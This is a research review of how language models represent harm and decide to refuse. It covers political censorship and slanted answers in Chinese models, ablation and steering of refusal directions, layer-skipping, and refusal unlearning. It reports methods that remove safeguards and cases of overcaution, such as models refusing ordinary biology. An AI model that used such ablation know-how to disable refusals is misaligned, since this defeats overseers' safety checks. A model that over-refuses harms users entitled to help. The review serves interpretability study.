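When asked directly, the three models can evidently distinguish an opinion from an attempt to mobilize people, but they sometimes refuse both. They may not make this distinction when deciding whether to refuse, because a direct question may prompt a computation that the original request doesn't. The comparison also mixes languages. Still, an inability to tell the two kinds of request apart probably doesn't explain the refusals.

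### A direction for political sensitivity

These experiments measured only the models' replies. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) looked for a representation of politically sensitive subjects inside open models. He compared 24 questions on subjects sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party with 24 similar questions on other subjects. For each model, he took the difference between the average activations on the two sets as a political-sensitivity direction. He also computed a safety direction from about 120 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts.

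In four of five models (Qwen3 8B, DeepSeek-R1 7B, Phi-4-mini and Yi-1.5 9B), the two directions were nearly perpendicular at every layer tested, with cosine similarities between −0.14 and 0.07. But the directions for ordinary harms such as hate speech and crime overlap strongly, so political sensitivity does not look like another harm category in these four models.

The exception was GLM-4 9B, from the Chinese company Zhipu, where the similarity was 0.93 in the early layers and fell to about zero in the late ones. The early similarity was only 0.16 when Frank used a broader set of political questions, so the overlap depended on the choice of questions. It also depended on the number of prompts. For Yi, an earlier estimate based on only eight pairs of safety prompts was 0.83, but the larger set gave 0.06.

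However, Frank reports that removing the safety direction from Qwen3 8B also removed its political censorship, although 35% of the replies in that test were still refusals. He says that safety refusals and political censorship may share a mechanism, but that his experiments don't settle the question.

Removing the political-sensitivity direction stopped political refusals in all five models tested this way. Removing a sentiment, formality, or random direction changed the refusal rate by at most 8.3 points. However, removing a direction computed from eight political topics together lowered Qwen3 8B's refusal rate only from 23.6% to about 18%. Removing a direction computed from questions about Tiananmen Square, where the Chinese army killed protesters in 1989, eliminated refusals of Tiananmen questions. The narrower direction may have worked better because much of what triggers the refusal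 is specific to one event.

Removing the direction affected the models' answers differently. In GLM, DeepSeek and Phi, accurate answers rose from 15 to 17 out of 32, and evasive ones fell from six to four. These changes are too small to support Frank's conclusion that the removal cleanly restores factual answers. Qwen3 8B stopped refusing but often described the wrong event, for example substituting Pearl Harbor for Tiananmen. Across several strengths of ablation, 39% of its answers named the wrong event and another 20% gave the wrong date. In Qwen, the direction apparently encodes which event the question concerns, as well as whether it is sensitive.

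### When perfect probe accuracy means nothing

Frank trained probes to separate the political questions from the comparison questions, and they were 100% accurate at every layer he tested in nine models. But in Qwen3 8B, probes that separated food from technology, or geography from music, were also 100% accurate. Probes trained on randomly shuffled labels were 100% accurate too, except in the model's earliest layers.

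Perfect accuracy on the training examples is not evidence that the model represents political sensitivity, because there were only 48 prompts, while each activation in Qwen3 8B consists of 4,096 numbers. When activations have many more dimensions than there are examples, a linear probe can almost always find a direction that fits the labels, whatever they are. For instance, if two prompts are at different points on a plane, a line can separate them whichever one is labelled political.

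For a better test, Frank trained each probe on five political subjects and tested it on a sixth, such as Tibet or Hong Kong. At the best layer of each of eight models, average accuracy was between 93.8% and 100%. Probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than guessing.

The models therefore represent something that the sensitive questions have in common, but it might just be the topic of China. In a later set of prompts, Frank paired a question about Tiananmen Square with one about the Berlin Wall, and a question about Xi Jinping with one about Vladimir Putin. If the earlier comparison questions were also mostly about other countries, a probe that detects any mention of China would generalize from Tibet to Hong Kong even if it didn't detect political sensitivity. Harmless questions about Chinese food or geography would distinguish the two explanations, because only a probe for China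 should flag them.

### Recognizing a topic without refusing

Yi-1.5 9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, was the clearest example of a model that recognizes political content without refusing. Probes could detect political content in its activations, but it refused none of the political questions in English and only 6.2% in Chinese. Frank concludes that recognizing a sensitive subject and acting on it are separate, and that further training never taught Yi to act on it. Yi resembles the models that recognize a harmful request and still comply.

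Frank describes Yi as showing no censorship, but his evidence covers only refusals. He didn't include Yi among the nine models whose answers he scored for political slant, and he left it out of his main results because of problems with the data.

A single model can also refuse one sensitive subject and answer others. In *How Alignment Routes* (2026), Frank asked Qwen3 8B eight questions on each of 15 sensitive subjects. The model refused all eight about Tiananmen Square, one about Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, and none about the other 13, which included Tibet, Taiwan and Xinjiang. The trigger here is close to a single entity, since political sensitivity in general should have produced refusals spread more evenly across the subjects.

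The name can affect the computation directly. One attention head in layer 17 of Qwen3 8B attends mainly to the sensitive word in political questions and to punctuation in the matched questions. But when Frank replaced this head's output on a sensitive question with its output on the matched one, he removed only about 1% of the difference in how unlikely the model found the matched question's answer. Switching the head off also reduced the contributions of five of six later heads to refusal, so it seems to be one early part of a larger mechanism.

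In a small set of 17 prompts, the same keyword produced different levels of political sensitivity depending on the rest of the question. Adding the political-sensitivity direction to the model's activations could make it refuse questions about other countries. At the highest strength, the model refused 75% of the questions matched to Xinjiang but none of those matched to Hong Kong. The model can therefore refuse a question that contains no Chinese name if something else produces the same internal signal.

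### From refusals to slanted answers

A model that stops refusing political questions may still censor its answers. Frank asked four Qwen models 16 sensitive questions in Chinese. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored each answer from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure party propaganda). The scores exclude refusals.

| Model | Release | Refused | Average slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | September 2024 | 6.2% | 4.33 |
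| Qwen3 8B | April 2025 | 25% | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | February 2026 | 0% | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | February 2026 | 0% | 5.00 |

Answers to comparable questions about Western events, such as the 1970 Kent State shootings, scored about 1. The Qwen3.5 models would appear the least censored of the four in a test that counted only refusals, although their answers were the most slanted.

The sample is small, since 25% of 16 questions is only four refusals, and all the models come from one company. Gemini may also have exaggerated the slant. In a separate set of 96 answers, it labelled 43 as evasive in the party's favour, but a human rater agreed on only 14. Human reviewers did confirm heavy slant in Qwen2.5 7B, though, finding propaganda in 94% of its answers to 32 prompts in Chinese. GLM-4 answered the same prompts accurately 88% of the time.

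Refusals and slanted answers may depend on the same feature. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compared Qwen3 8B with Llama 3.1 8B using a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns features for two models together. Some of the crosscoder's features were reserved for each model alone. One Qwen-only feature represented alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Without steering, Qwen refused a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature made Qwen answer with propaganda, and weakening the feature made its answer more truthful.

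This feature covers more than any one event, and strengthening it made the model bring up the party even when asked about other countries. Strengthening narrower features for the status of Taiwan and Hong Kong made the model repeat the party's position on those subjects. A feature for Falun Gong had no consistent effect. The broad feature appeared in all three training runs of the crosscoder, but the narrower ones appeared in only two, so the evidence for them is weaker.

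*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 rarely refused outright to comment on topics from articles that Chinese authorities had censored. The audit, run in early 2025, put 646 of these topics to the model in Chinese through DeepSeek's own service. Only 12 requests (1.9%) produced an error message or a blank reply. In another 72 cases (11.1%), the model's written reasoning mentioned the topic, but its final answer contained none of the topic's keywords. Neither happened with 20 comparison topics unrelated to Chinese politics.

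The 1.9% figure counts only errors and blank replies. A written refusal that didn't name the topic would be among the 72 replies. Even if all 72 were refusals, the total would be 13%, far below DeepSeek's refusal rate of 90.3% for requests about China in the place-swapping experiment. The two studies used different versions of DeepSeek, languages and tasks, so a Chinese subject alone evidently doesn't determine whether the model refuses. Asking for a comment on a social issue may also be less sensitive than asking for help with political activity.

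When Liu and colleagues repeated the place-swapping experiment in Chinese, the Chinese models' refusal gap between China and foreign democracies fell from 62 points to less than 20, while the effect of organizing stayed close to 30 points. Around 22% of the political answers were heavily qualified or partly evasive, compared with 2.2% in English. Counting these answers as failures to help widened the gap between places to 32 points, still much smaller than in English. One possible reason is that a request written in Chinese already suggests a connection with China, whichever city it names.

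*Refusal Steering* (2025) gives examples of other Chinese models that changed the subject, left out information or repeated official narratives instead of refusing. Refusal rates therefore only partly measure how strongly an entity affects a model's answers.

### Filters outside the model

Liu and colleagues counted blocks by a provider's content filter as refusals, so the 86.1% rate for requests about China includes both filter blocks and the model's own refusals. A filter triggered by Chinese place names could produce a large gap between China and other places even if the model itself refused requests about all of them at the same rate.

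Filters clearly affect at least one of the tested models. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions on Moonshot's own service but answered all of them when the researchers sent identical requests through another company's service. The blocked material was often harmless. A clothing company's financial report set off both Moonshot's and Zhipu's filters because it mentioned business disruption from the Hong Kong protests.

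Filter blocks can substantially change a model's refusal rate. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), Moonshot's filter blocked 55 of 200 prompts critical of China before its newer model, Kimi K3, could respond.

Some refusals come from the model itself rather than from a filter. In the petition example, Kimi K2.6 replied with its own explanation of lawful ways to express an opinion in China, instead of an error message. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) cites research that found censorship in DeepSeek-R1's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and not only in the hosted service. Frank stopped Qwen3 8B from refusing questions about Tiananmen Square by changing its activations, so a filter wasn't causing those refusals.

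Even without filters, the place-swapping experiment couldn't show why the Chinese models respond to requests about China as they do. Chinese regulations require providers to restrict content that threatens state power or social stability, and developers may have trained their models to comply. The models could also have learned some of the pattern from censored or state-controlled text. To separate these causes, researchers could run the same prompts on a model's weights before and after its refusal training, without a provider's filter.

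## Where words, entities, categories and the decision appear across layers

When a user asks a chat model how to make a bomb, dozens of layers process the request before the model produces the first word of its answer. Researchers have measured what different models represent at various layers. Their results give a fairly clear order in which these representations appear, but not the exact layers.

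### From the object to a signal for refusal

An early experiment on Llama 2 7B compared 16 harmful requests with 16 harmless ones. All had the form "Tell me how to make a ..." and differed only in the object, such as a bomb or a pie. The researchers used patching, which means replacing an activation in one run of the model with the activation from the same place in another run. They copied activations from harmful requests into runs on harmless ones, and measured

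refusal score = score for "Sorry" − score for "Sure"

where each score is the model's raw preference for that word as the start of its answer. Patching raised the refusal score in three regions:

- In the early layers, it worked at the object's own token, where it in effect turned "pie" into "bomb". The rest of the model then processed a request for a bomb.
- Between about layers 5 and 15 of 32, it worked at a token in the marker that ends the user's turn. In one example, the model refused but still wrote about pies, warning that making one could be dangerous.
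- In the late layers, it worked at the last token of the prompt, where it replaced the model's output almost directly.

The middle region is the most informative. Its token was the same punctuation mark in every request, but it carried a signal that caused refusal without changing the object the model wrote about. Attention heads in layers 5 to 10 supplied most of this signal. Patching only six of them made the model's response cautious about harmful ingredients in the pie, and doubling their contribution made the model refuse.

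Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, looked for heads that pick out the harmful word in six models, including Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They used minimal pairs such as a request to make a bomb and a request to make a model, and calculated for each head

detection score = attention to "bomb" − attention to "model"

with both measured from the last token of the prompt. The highest-scoring heads were mostly in the early and middle layers. Switching them off weakened the contribution of later heads that push the model towards refusal.

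Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that Qwen3.5 4B attended about equally to alarming and neutral words. The results are compatible because Chu and colleagues selected the heads with the largest differences, and their word swaps changed what the user was asking for. These swaps, like swapping sarin for aspirin, don't show which of the four candidate triggers the heads respond to.

Models recognize familiar entities at a similar stage, around layer 9 in Gemma 2 2B.

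### Harm categories after one layer

Information about the harm category reaches the end of the prompt in very early layers. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognize ten harm categories from Qwen2.5 7B's activations at the last token of the prompt. They trained it on 10,583 harmful prompts and tested it on 982 others. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random prompt from a category above a random prompt from outside that category, so guessing gives 0.5.

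The average AUROC was 0.903 at layer 0, the first of 28, and 0.937 at layer 22, which had performed best on a separate validation set. With shuffled labels, the average was 0.497. At layer 22, AUROC ranged from 0.889 for harassment to 0.972 for hate.

The early figure probably reflects vocabulary. The last token of the prompt belongs to the chat format and is always the same, so its original vector contains nothing about the request. At layer 0, the classifier must have relied on information from a single round of attention, with no earlier layer to combine words into phrases. That information is close to a weighted count of the words in the request. This is often enough to identify the category, since a prompt containing "rifle" is likely to be about weapons and one containing "cocaine" about drugs.

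By layer 22, the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order had fallen from 9.7% to 6.3%. Later layers may have resolved some prompts whose words were ambiguous. Researchers could check this by comparing the classifier with one that uses only a list of each prompt's words, or by testing it on requests that contain no telltale words.

All the prompts were harmful, so the experiment shows that the model can distinguish weapons from drugs, but not that it can distinguish a request for a weapon from a harmless question about one. It also doesn't show that refusal depends on the category.

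### Harm at the end of the request, refusal after it

Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so a direction computed from these two groups could represent either harmfulness or refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by studying harmful requests that a model answered and harmless requests that it refused.

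The researchers compared the last token of the user's request with the last token of the whole prompt, which is the decision position. The full request is available at both. But when they removed the tokens that follow the request, models refused far fewer harmful requests, which suggested that processing at those tokens is important for refusal.

At each position, they located the group of refused harmful requests and the group of answered harmless ones. They then checked which group each kind of mistake was closer to:

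| Mistake | At the last token of the request | At the decision position |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, answered | refused harmful requests | answered harmless requests |
| Harmless request, refused | answered harmless requests | refused harmful requests |

Activations at the last token of the request group by harm, while those at the decision position group by what the model is about to do. The researchers also examined neighbouring tokens, but activations grouped by harm in every model only at the last token of the request.

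These groupings could also arise if the model still assesses harm at the decision position but misjudges the requests it mishandles. To test this, Zhao and colleagues computed a harm direction at the last token of the request and a refusal direction at the decision position. In Llama 2, the two had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, although adding either one made the model refuse harmless requests.

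They then asked the model whether a request could cause harm, telling it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. This reverses the usual connection between harm and refusal, because the correct answer for a harmful request now sounds like agreement. Their examples were:

| Request | Answer without steering | After steering with the harm direction | After adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
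| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The bomb example shows the difference between the two directions most clearly. Adding the refusal direction made the model answer "No", which in this test means that making a bomb could not cause harm. The refusal direction therefore pushes the model towards words of refusal even when those words mean that something is harmless, while the harm direction changes the model's judgement of harm.

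When Reblitz-Richardson repeated the steering test, adding the harm direction reversed 33% of replies in Qwen2.5 14B and 23% in Llama 3.1 8B. But it reversed none in a stricter test of Llama that used random directions as a control. Another concern is that the last token of a request depends on the user's wording. If harmful requests tend to end in different words from harmless ones, part of the harm direction could represent those words.

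Harm directions varied more between harm categories than refusal directions did. This suggests that the model still represents the kind of harm at the end of the request, but that the refusal direction it uses a few tokens later lacks much of this detail. The result fits both the funnel that Lindsey and colleagues proposed for Claude 3.5 Haiku and the shift from word-specific to shared information in Qwen3.5 4B.

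Refusal may start to form before the decision position. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) reports that small Llama and Qwen models construct refusal most actively at the token immediately after the harmful phrase.

The layer where harm is easiest to detect may also differ from the layer that matters most for refusal. In Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers, *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that harmful and harmless prompts were furthest apart in layers 6 to 10. Layer 7 separated them more strongly than layer 10, but layer 10 was the best place to intervene. At layer 7, no single intervention strength worked for both causing and preventing refusal.

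### What the refusal decision depends on

To find out which information affects refusal, Reblitz-Richardson studied OLMo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI.

The activations at the decision position varied along relatively few dimensions. The participation ratio estimates this number, and a ratio of 10 means the variation is spread about as widely as if it filled ten dimensions equally. The ratio was between 8.6 and 14.7 in the four models, although each activation contains thousands of numbers. At tokens within the request, the ratio was above 40 in OLMo.

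At OLMo's decision position, the cosine similarity between unrelated directions can reach 0.41 by chance, compared with the 0.01 expected in the full activation space. A similarity of 0.3 between two refusal directions at that position would therefore be weak evidence that they share a mechanism.

The main experiment swapped activations between matched requests, such as one for help embezzling from an employer and one for help managing the employer's money honestly. Reblitz-Richardson recorded the change along the refusal direction and along a direction for moral judgement, which separates approving answers from disapproving ones, and then restricted the patch to a few directions that distinguish moral from neutral text:

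transfer = effect of the restricted patch / effect of the full patch

For example, if a full patch moves refusal by 10 units and a restricted patch moves it by 2.4, the transfer is 0.24. The test is nested because each larger set of directions contains the smaller ones. These are the results for OLMo:

| Information patched | Transfer to moral judgement | Transfer to refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 moral direction | 0.05 | 0.03 |
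| 3 moral directions | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 moral directions | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 moral directions | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Harm direction only | not reported | 0.33 |

Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo depends on a narrow harm signal, because the effect on refusal stopped growing after three moral directions and a single harm direction did at least as well as all 16.

The statistical evidence is weaker than it appears in the table. A direct estimate of the difference between judgement and refusal was 0.21, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.39, so the true difference could be zero. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that settling whether there is a difference would take about 140 pairs instead of 42.

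The harm direction accounts for only a third of the full patch's effect on refusal, so general harm may not be the only trigger.

The other models gave different results:

| Model | What refusal seems to depend on | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | broad moral information | transfer of 0.85 to refusal and 0.79 to judgement, and 0.59 with the harm direction only |
| Qwen2.5 7B | more than a single harm direction, but how much more is unclear | transfer of 0.54 to refusal, and 0.38 with the harm direction only, from 19 pairs |
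| GPT-OSS 20B | harm | the refusal direction had a similarity of 0.49 to the harm direction and 0.13 to other moral information |

The evidence for GPT-OSS is only correlational, because Reblitz-Richardson did not run the patching test on it. The contrast between OLMo and Llama is also smaller when they are compared at the same depth. The Llama figures come from layer 12. At that layer, OLMo's transfer was 0.43 to refusal and 0.53 to judgement, much closer together than in the main test.

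The models also differed in how early refusal was determined. In Llama, patching out the harmful content reduced refusal at layers 8, 12 and 14 but had no clear effect at layer 16 of 32, apparently because refusal was already determined by then. In OLMo, the same change still reduced refusal at layer 16.

GPT-OSS could change its decision even later, while writing out its reasoning. When Reblitz-Richardson started the reasoning with an argument that a harmless request was harmful, the model refused all seven requests tested. Starting it with an argument that the request was harmless made the model comply with six of ten requests it had been refusing, and with five of the ten in a repeat. So for a model that reasons before it answers, no layer of the first pass through the prompt contains the final decision.

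### Turning the decision into words

Refusal shows up in the model's choice of words much later than harm does in its activations. To measure this, Weng and colleagues converted the residual stream at each layer into scores for the next word, as if that layer were the last, and calculated

refusal evidence = log(total weight of refusing words) − log(total weight of complying words)

writing by one part = refusal evidence after its output − refusal evidence before it

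A component's harm-selective writing is the average amount it adds to refusal evidence on harmful prompts minus the average amount it adds on harmless ones. For example, if an MLP adds an average of 3 on harmful prompts and 0.5 on harmless ones, its harm-selective writing is 2.5.

In all 36 models (18 pairs of base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families), harm was easier to read from attention output than from MLP output, especially in the early layers. Adding the attention output to the residual stream also made harmful and harmless prompts easier to separate there, while adding the MLP output made almost no difference. But in every post-trained model, the MLPs added more of the refusal signal to the residual stream than attention did.

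Post-training also seemed to move this writing towards the end of the model. The last quarter of the layers contributed a median of 23.01% of the MLPs' positive writing in the base models, about what an even spread would give, and 63.86% in the post-trained ones. The method reads middle layers as if they were the last, so it can miss information they store in another form and make refusal appear later than it does. This can't fully explain the concentration, because the same method found no such concentration in the base models. However, the researchers used the chat format only for the post-trained models. When they gave six pairs the same input, the post-trained models still wrote refusal more strongly, but the distribution across layers varied.

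Earlier attention layers appear to influence refusal partly through later MLPs. In patching experiments, changing the output of earlier attention layers shifted the final refusal evidence. Restoring the later MLP outputs to their original values then removed much of that shift, while restoring later attention outputs removed considerably less.

In six Qwen models that can reason before answering, harm remained readable throughout the written reasoning, but the MLPs contributed little to refusal a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through. Their median contribution jumped to 16.76 at the start of the answer. It was also high there (13.94) with reasoning switched off.

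Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, found a similar separation in Sarvam 30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages. In this mixture-of-experts model, most layers have many small MLPs, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. The researchers gave the model matched harmful and harmless prompts in six languages.

The harm direction was nearly the same in every language at layer 11 of 19, with a cosine similarity of about 0.90 between English and the Indian languages. A probe could identify the language only 40% of the time at that layer, compared with 99.6% at layer 1. The model therefore represented harm in a way that depended little on the words of any one language.

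The change in activations that accompanied a refusal was almost perpendicular to this harm direction. It was small in the early layers and largest at layer 18, the last one, though some of this growth may only reflect that layer's unusually large activations. A separate, more informative estimate of each part's influence on the refusing word gave +9.5 for the experts in layer 18, −8.9 for the attention in that layer and nearly zero for all other layers. When the researchers halved the output of layer 18's attention, the model refused 54% of the harmful prompts it had previously answered.

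By layer 18, the experts most closely associated with harm depended heavily on the language. At layer 11, five to seven of the top ten for English were also in the top ten for each Indian language, but at layer 18 at most two were. This could explain why the model recognizes harm in every language but refuses less reliably in some.

The harm direction could still cause refusals if the researchers added it early enough. Adding it at layer 10 for one pass made a refusing word more likely at that layer, but the effect disappeared by the output. When they added it again for every token the model generated, the model refused 65% of harmful prompts it had previously answered and 4% of harmless ones. A random direction of the same size turned about 13% of answers into refusals. In a separate comparison of layers, steering worked on 93% of prompts at layer 8, 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14.

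Steering early in this model can therefore change the decision, while the wording appears only in the last layers. The researchers found a similar opposition in the late layers of Qwen3 30B, where experts at layer 47 promote refusal and attention at layer 40 opposes it. The Qwen version they tested does not reason before answering, so their findings about repeated steering apply only to Sarvam.

Howard and colleagues tracked the layer at which "sorry" became the most likely next word in 17 refusals by Qwen2.5 7B. It ranked first in none of them at layer 18, in 14 at layer 22, and in all 17 by layer 23. They caution that this does not show where the model decides to refuse.

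Late layers can still determine whether a refusal happens. *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) studied versions of Llama 3 8B that skip some layers to save computation. One version that skips only layers in the second half gave harmful answers to 41.67% of requests in a test set, compared with 8.33% for the full model. Even when harm was detectable in earlier layers, running or skipping a single later layer could change whether the answer was safe. But restoring a skipped layer sometimes made answers less safe, so late layers do not all favour refusal.

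### Comparing depth between models

Layer numbers from different models are not comparable. Layer 11 is past the middle of Sarvam's 19 layers but only about a third of the way through OLMo's 32. Weng and colleagues therefore use relative depth:

relative depth = layer number / (number of layers − 1)

with layers numbered from 0. This puts layer 11 at 61% in Sarvam and 35% in OLMo.

Relative depth corrects for the number of layers, but the same processing stage may still occur at different relative depths in different models. Arditi and colleagues took their refusal direction from about 39% of the way through Llama 3 8B and 78% of the way through Qwen 72B. Where a stage appears also depends on the token position and on whether researchers use a probe, steering or the model's word scores.

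Measuring at the wrong depth can even reverse a result. Reblitz-Richardson compared how strongly refusal responds to adding and to removing harmful content:

asymmetry = (effect of adding − effect of removing) / (effect of adding + effect of removing)

with both effects taken as positive sizes. At layer 16 of Llama, the effects were 0.142 and 0.014, which gives 0.128 / 0.156 = 0.82. At layer 12, the asymmetry was −0.28. Llama had looked like a model whose refusals are easy to trigger and hard to undo, but only because the first measurement came after it had settled on refusing.

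Models with the same number of layers may also differ because of chance in training. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave small models the same safety training and compared which disguised harmful requests each one failed to refuse. These failures had a correlation of 0.984 between models that shared a pretraining run, but 0.811 between models from separate runs on the same data. The comparison covered behaviour rather than layers, but the difference is a reason to expect some variation inside the models too.

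The depths below are therefore approximate locations in particular models:

| Stage | Token position | Relative depth | Evidence | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object of the request | the object's token | early layers | patching turns "pie" into "bomb" | Llama 2 7B |
| Harm category, probably from vocabulary | last token of the prompt | 0% | classifier | Qwen2.5 7B |
| Harm category, slightly clearer | last token of the prompt | 81% | classifier | Qwen2.5 7B |
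| Known entity | last token of the name | 36% | features and steering | Gemma 2 2B |
| Refusal signal without the object | marker after the request | 16–48% | patching | Llama 2 7B |
| Harm, separate from refusal | last token of the request | middle layers | grouping of mistakes and steering | Llama 2 and other chat models |
| Harm direction shared between languages | the prompt | 61% | similarity of directions | Sarvam 30B |
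| Refusal already settled | decision position | by 52% | patching | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Most writing of refusal by MLPs | start of the answer | 75–100% | word scores and patching | 18 post-trained models |
| "Sorry" becomes the most likely word | start of the answer | 81–85% | word scores | Qwen2.5 7B |

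## New harms, disguised requests and retrained models

Training a model to refuse one kind of harmful request should affect how it answers other kinds if it checks for harm in general, but not if it relies on a list of forbidden items. Researchers have tested this both by strengthening refusal in one harm category and by removing it.

### Training refusal in one harm category

In *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) strengthened refusal in six Llama and Gemma models, targeting one category at a time: crime, hate, sexual content, unqualified health advice or unqualified legal advice.

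1. They gave the model harmful prompts from the category, followed by the opening of either a refusal or a compliant answer. They ranked the MLPs' output channels by how much each contributed to the difference in the model's predictions.
2. They kept the top 15% or 20% of channels as the category's refusal circuit.
3. They trained one copy of the model to refuse the prompts and another to comply, changing only the weights in the circuit.
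4. They added a multiple of the difference to the original model:

new weights = original weights + α × (weights of refusing copy − weights of complying copy)

Llama 3.1 8B, which had refused 1.2% to 1.4% of harmless prompts, changed as follows:

| Category trained | Harmful prompts refused before | Harmful prompts refused after | Harmless prompts refused after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 42.2% | 83.6% | 2.6% |
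| Hate | 61.8% | 83.6% | 1.0% |
| Sexual content | 8.4% | 63.8% | 7.2% |
| Health advice | 12.2% | 51.4% | 10.8% |
| Legal advice | 4.4% | 42.6% | 6.2% |

The researchers call this selective refusal because the model still answered most harmless prompts. However, they seem to have used the same harmless prompts for every category, since a simpler steering method made Gemma 3 4B refuse exactly 68.0% of them each time. The low refusal rates on these prompts therefore don't show that a model trained to refuse unqualified legal advice still answers ordinary legal questions.

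Refusal was not selective between harm categories. Kasliwal and colleagues tested each trained version of Llama on SORRY-Bench prompts from all five:

| Test prompts | Refused before training | After training on the same category | After training on one of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 88.3% | 98.3% | 95.6–98.9% |
| Hate | 76.2% | 86.2% | 95.0–96.2% |
| Sexual content | 67.5% | 97.5% | 92.5–97.5% |
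| Health advice | 50.0% | 80.0% | 80.0–90.0% |
| Legal advice | 65.0% | 100.0% | 95.0–100.0% |

Training on any other category raised refusal of hateful prompts more than training on hate did. The spillover varied more in Gemma 3 4B, which refused 30% of the legal prompts before training. It refused 95% of them after training on crime, 75% after training on legal advice and 55% after training on hate. Some of these test sets are very small. The health set probably has ten prompts, so one answer changes its refusal rate by ten points.

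The circuits also overlapped. Kasliwal and colleagues measured this in Llama 3.1 8B with the Jaccard index:

J = channels in both circuits / channels in either circuit

The average Jaccard index (J) was 0.571. For two circuits of equal size, that means 73% of the channels in each also belong to the other (2J / (1 + J)), compared with 20% for channels picked at random. Some of this overlap may come from the method, because the researchers found all five circuits with the same collection of refusing and complying openings.

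The circuits look less important in Gemma after a control experiment that trained the lowest-ranked channels instead. In Llama, training those channels raised refusal of harmful prompts by an average of 20 points less than training the circuits did. In Gemma 3 4B the difference was only about 4 points, and for health advice the circuits did worse than the lowest-ranked channels.

The spillover is hard to explain if refusal relies on a separate list for each category. But these models had already been through general safety training and refused some prompts in every category. The experiment therefore shows that strengthening refusal in one category strengthens it in others, but not that a model would refuse a kind of harm it had never learned to refuse. A stricter test would leave one category out of safety training entirely, then measure how often the model refuses requests in that category.

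### Removing refusal in one category

Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, did the reverse. They collected a model's own refusals in one category and trained the model to make those replies less likely, without showing it any harmful answers. They did this for cybersecurity and, separately, for a category they called safety, which consisted of 637 prompts from four public test sets. These are the refusal rates for Mistral 7B:

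| Test prompts | Original model | Cybersecurity refusals removed | Safety refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67% | 6% | 10% |
| Safety | 94% | 64% | 37% |
| Bias | 96.5% | 94.5% | 39.5% |
| Toxicity | 100% | 99% | 96.5% |
| Privacy | 28% | 28% | 9.5% |

This pattern fits neither imagined model. If the model used a list, removing the cybersecurity entries should not have affected its refusal of safety prompts. If it used a single test for harm, removing either set of refusals should have weakened all the others about equally, but refusal of toxic prompts hardly changed. In Qwen 2.5 7B, removing cybersecurity refusals also had a narrow effect, lowering refusal of safety prompts only from 98% to 91%. Removing safety refusals again had a broad effect.

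Mushtaq and colleagues looked for an explanation in Mistral's activations at layer 5. The cybersecurity direction was most similar to the activations for safety prompts, and the safety direction resembled the activations for every other category. Spillover therefore followed similarity, although two interventions are little evidence for a general rule. The breadth of the safety prompts may also contribute, since training on them covered more kinds of request. The category-specific signals that Park and colleagues isolated could make transfer uneven too.

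Adding refusal examples from the other categories to the training limited the loss of refusals, but unevenly. Mistral's refusal rate returned to 69.5% on cybersecurity prompts but reached only 56.5% on biased prompts.

Different categories of harmful answer also depend on some of the same weights. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for weights that contribute to harmful answers but matter little for ordinary tasks, and set them to zero. These were at most 0.001% of all weights, or about 80,000 in an 8-billion-parameter model. Removing the weights found with malware prompts also reduced harmful answers about hate speech and physical harm, even though the researchers had excluded prompts that belonged to both malware and the category being tested.

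Harmful answers also fell sharply in models that the researchers had prevented from refusing, so stronger refusal doesn't fully explain this effect. The altered models could still recognize harmful requests and explain their risks. But they refused harmless questions about financial advice more often, so even an edit aimed at harmful answers affected a related harmless topic.

### Hazardous and ordinary biology

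*BioRefusalAudit* (DeLeeuw, 2026) tested whether five small models can tell hazardous biology from ordinary biology. A general test for harm would have to make this distinction. The study used 23 prompts on ordinary biology, 30 on research with both good and bad uses, and 22 close to a hazard.

| Model | Ordinary biology refused | Prompts close to a hazard refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 30% | 91% |
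| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 83% | 95% |
| Phi-3-mini | 87% | 95% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0% | 0% |

The fifth model, Gemma 4 E2B, refused 65 of the 75 prompts when they included the usual chat markers and none when they didn't. Llama separated the two kinds of biology fairly well, while Qwen and Phi seem to have reacted to the subject as a whole.

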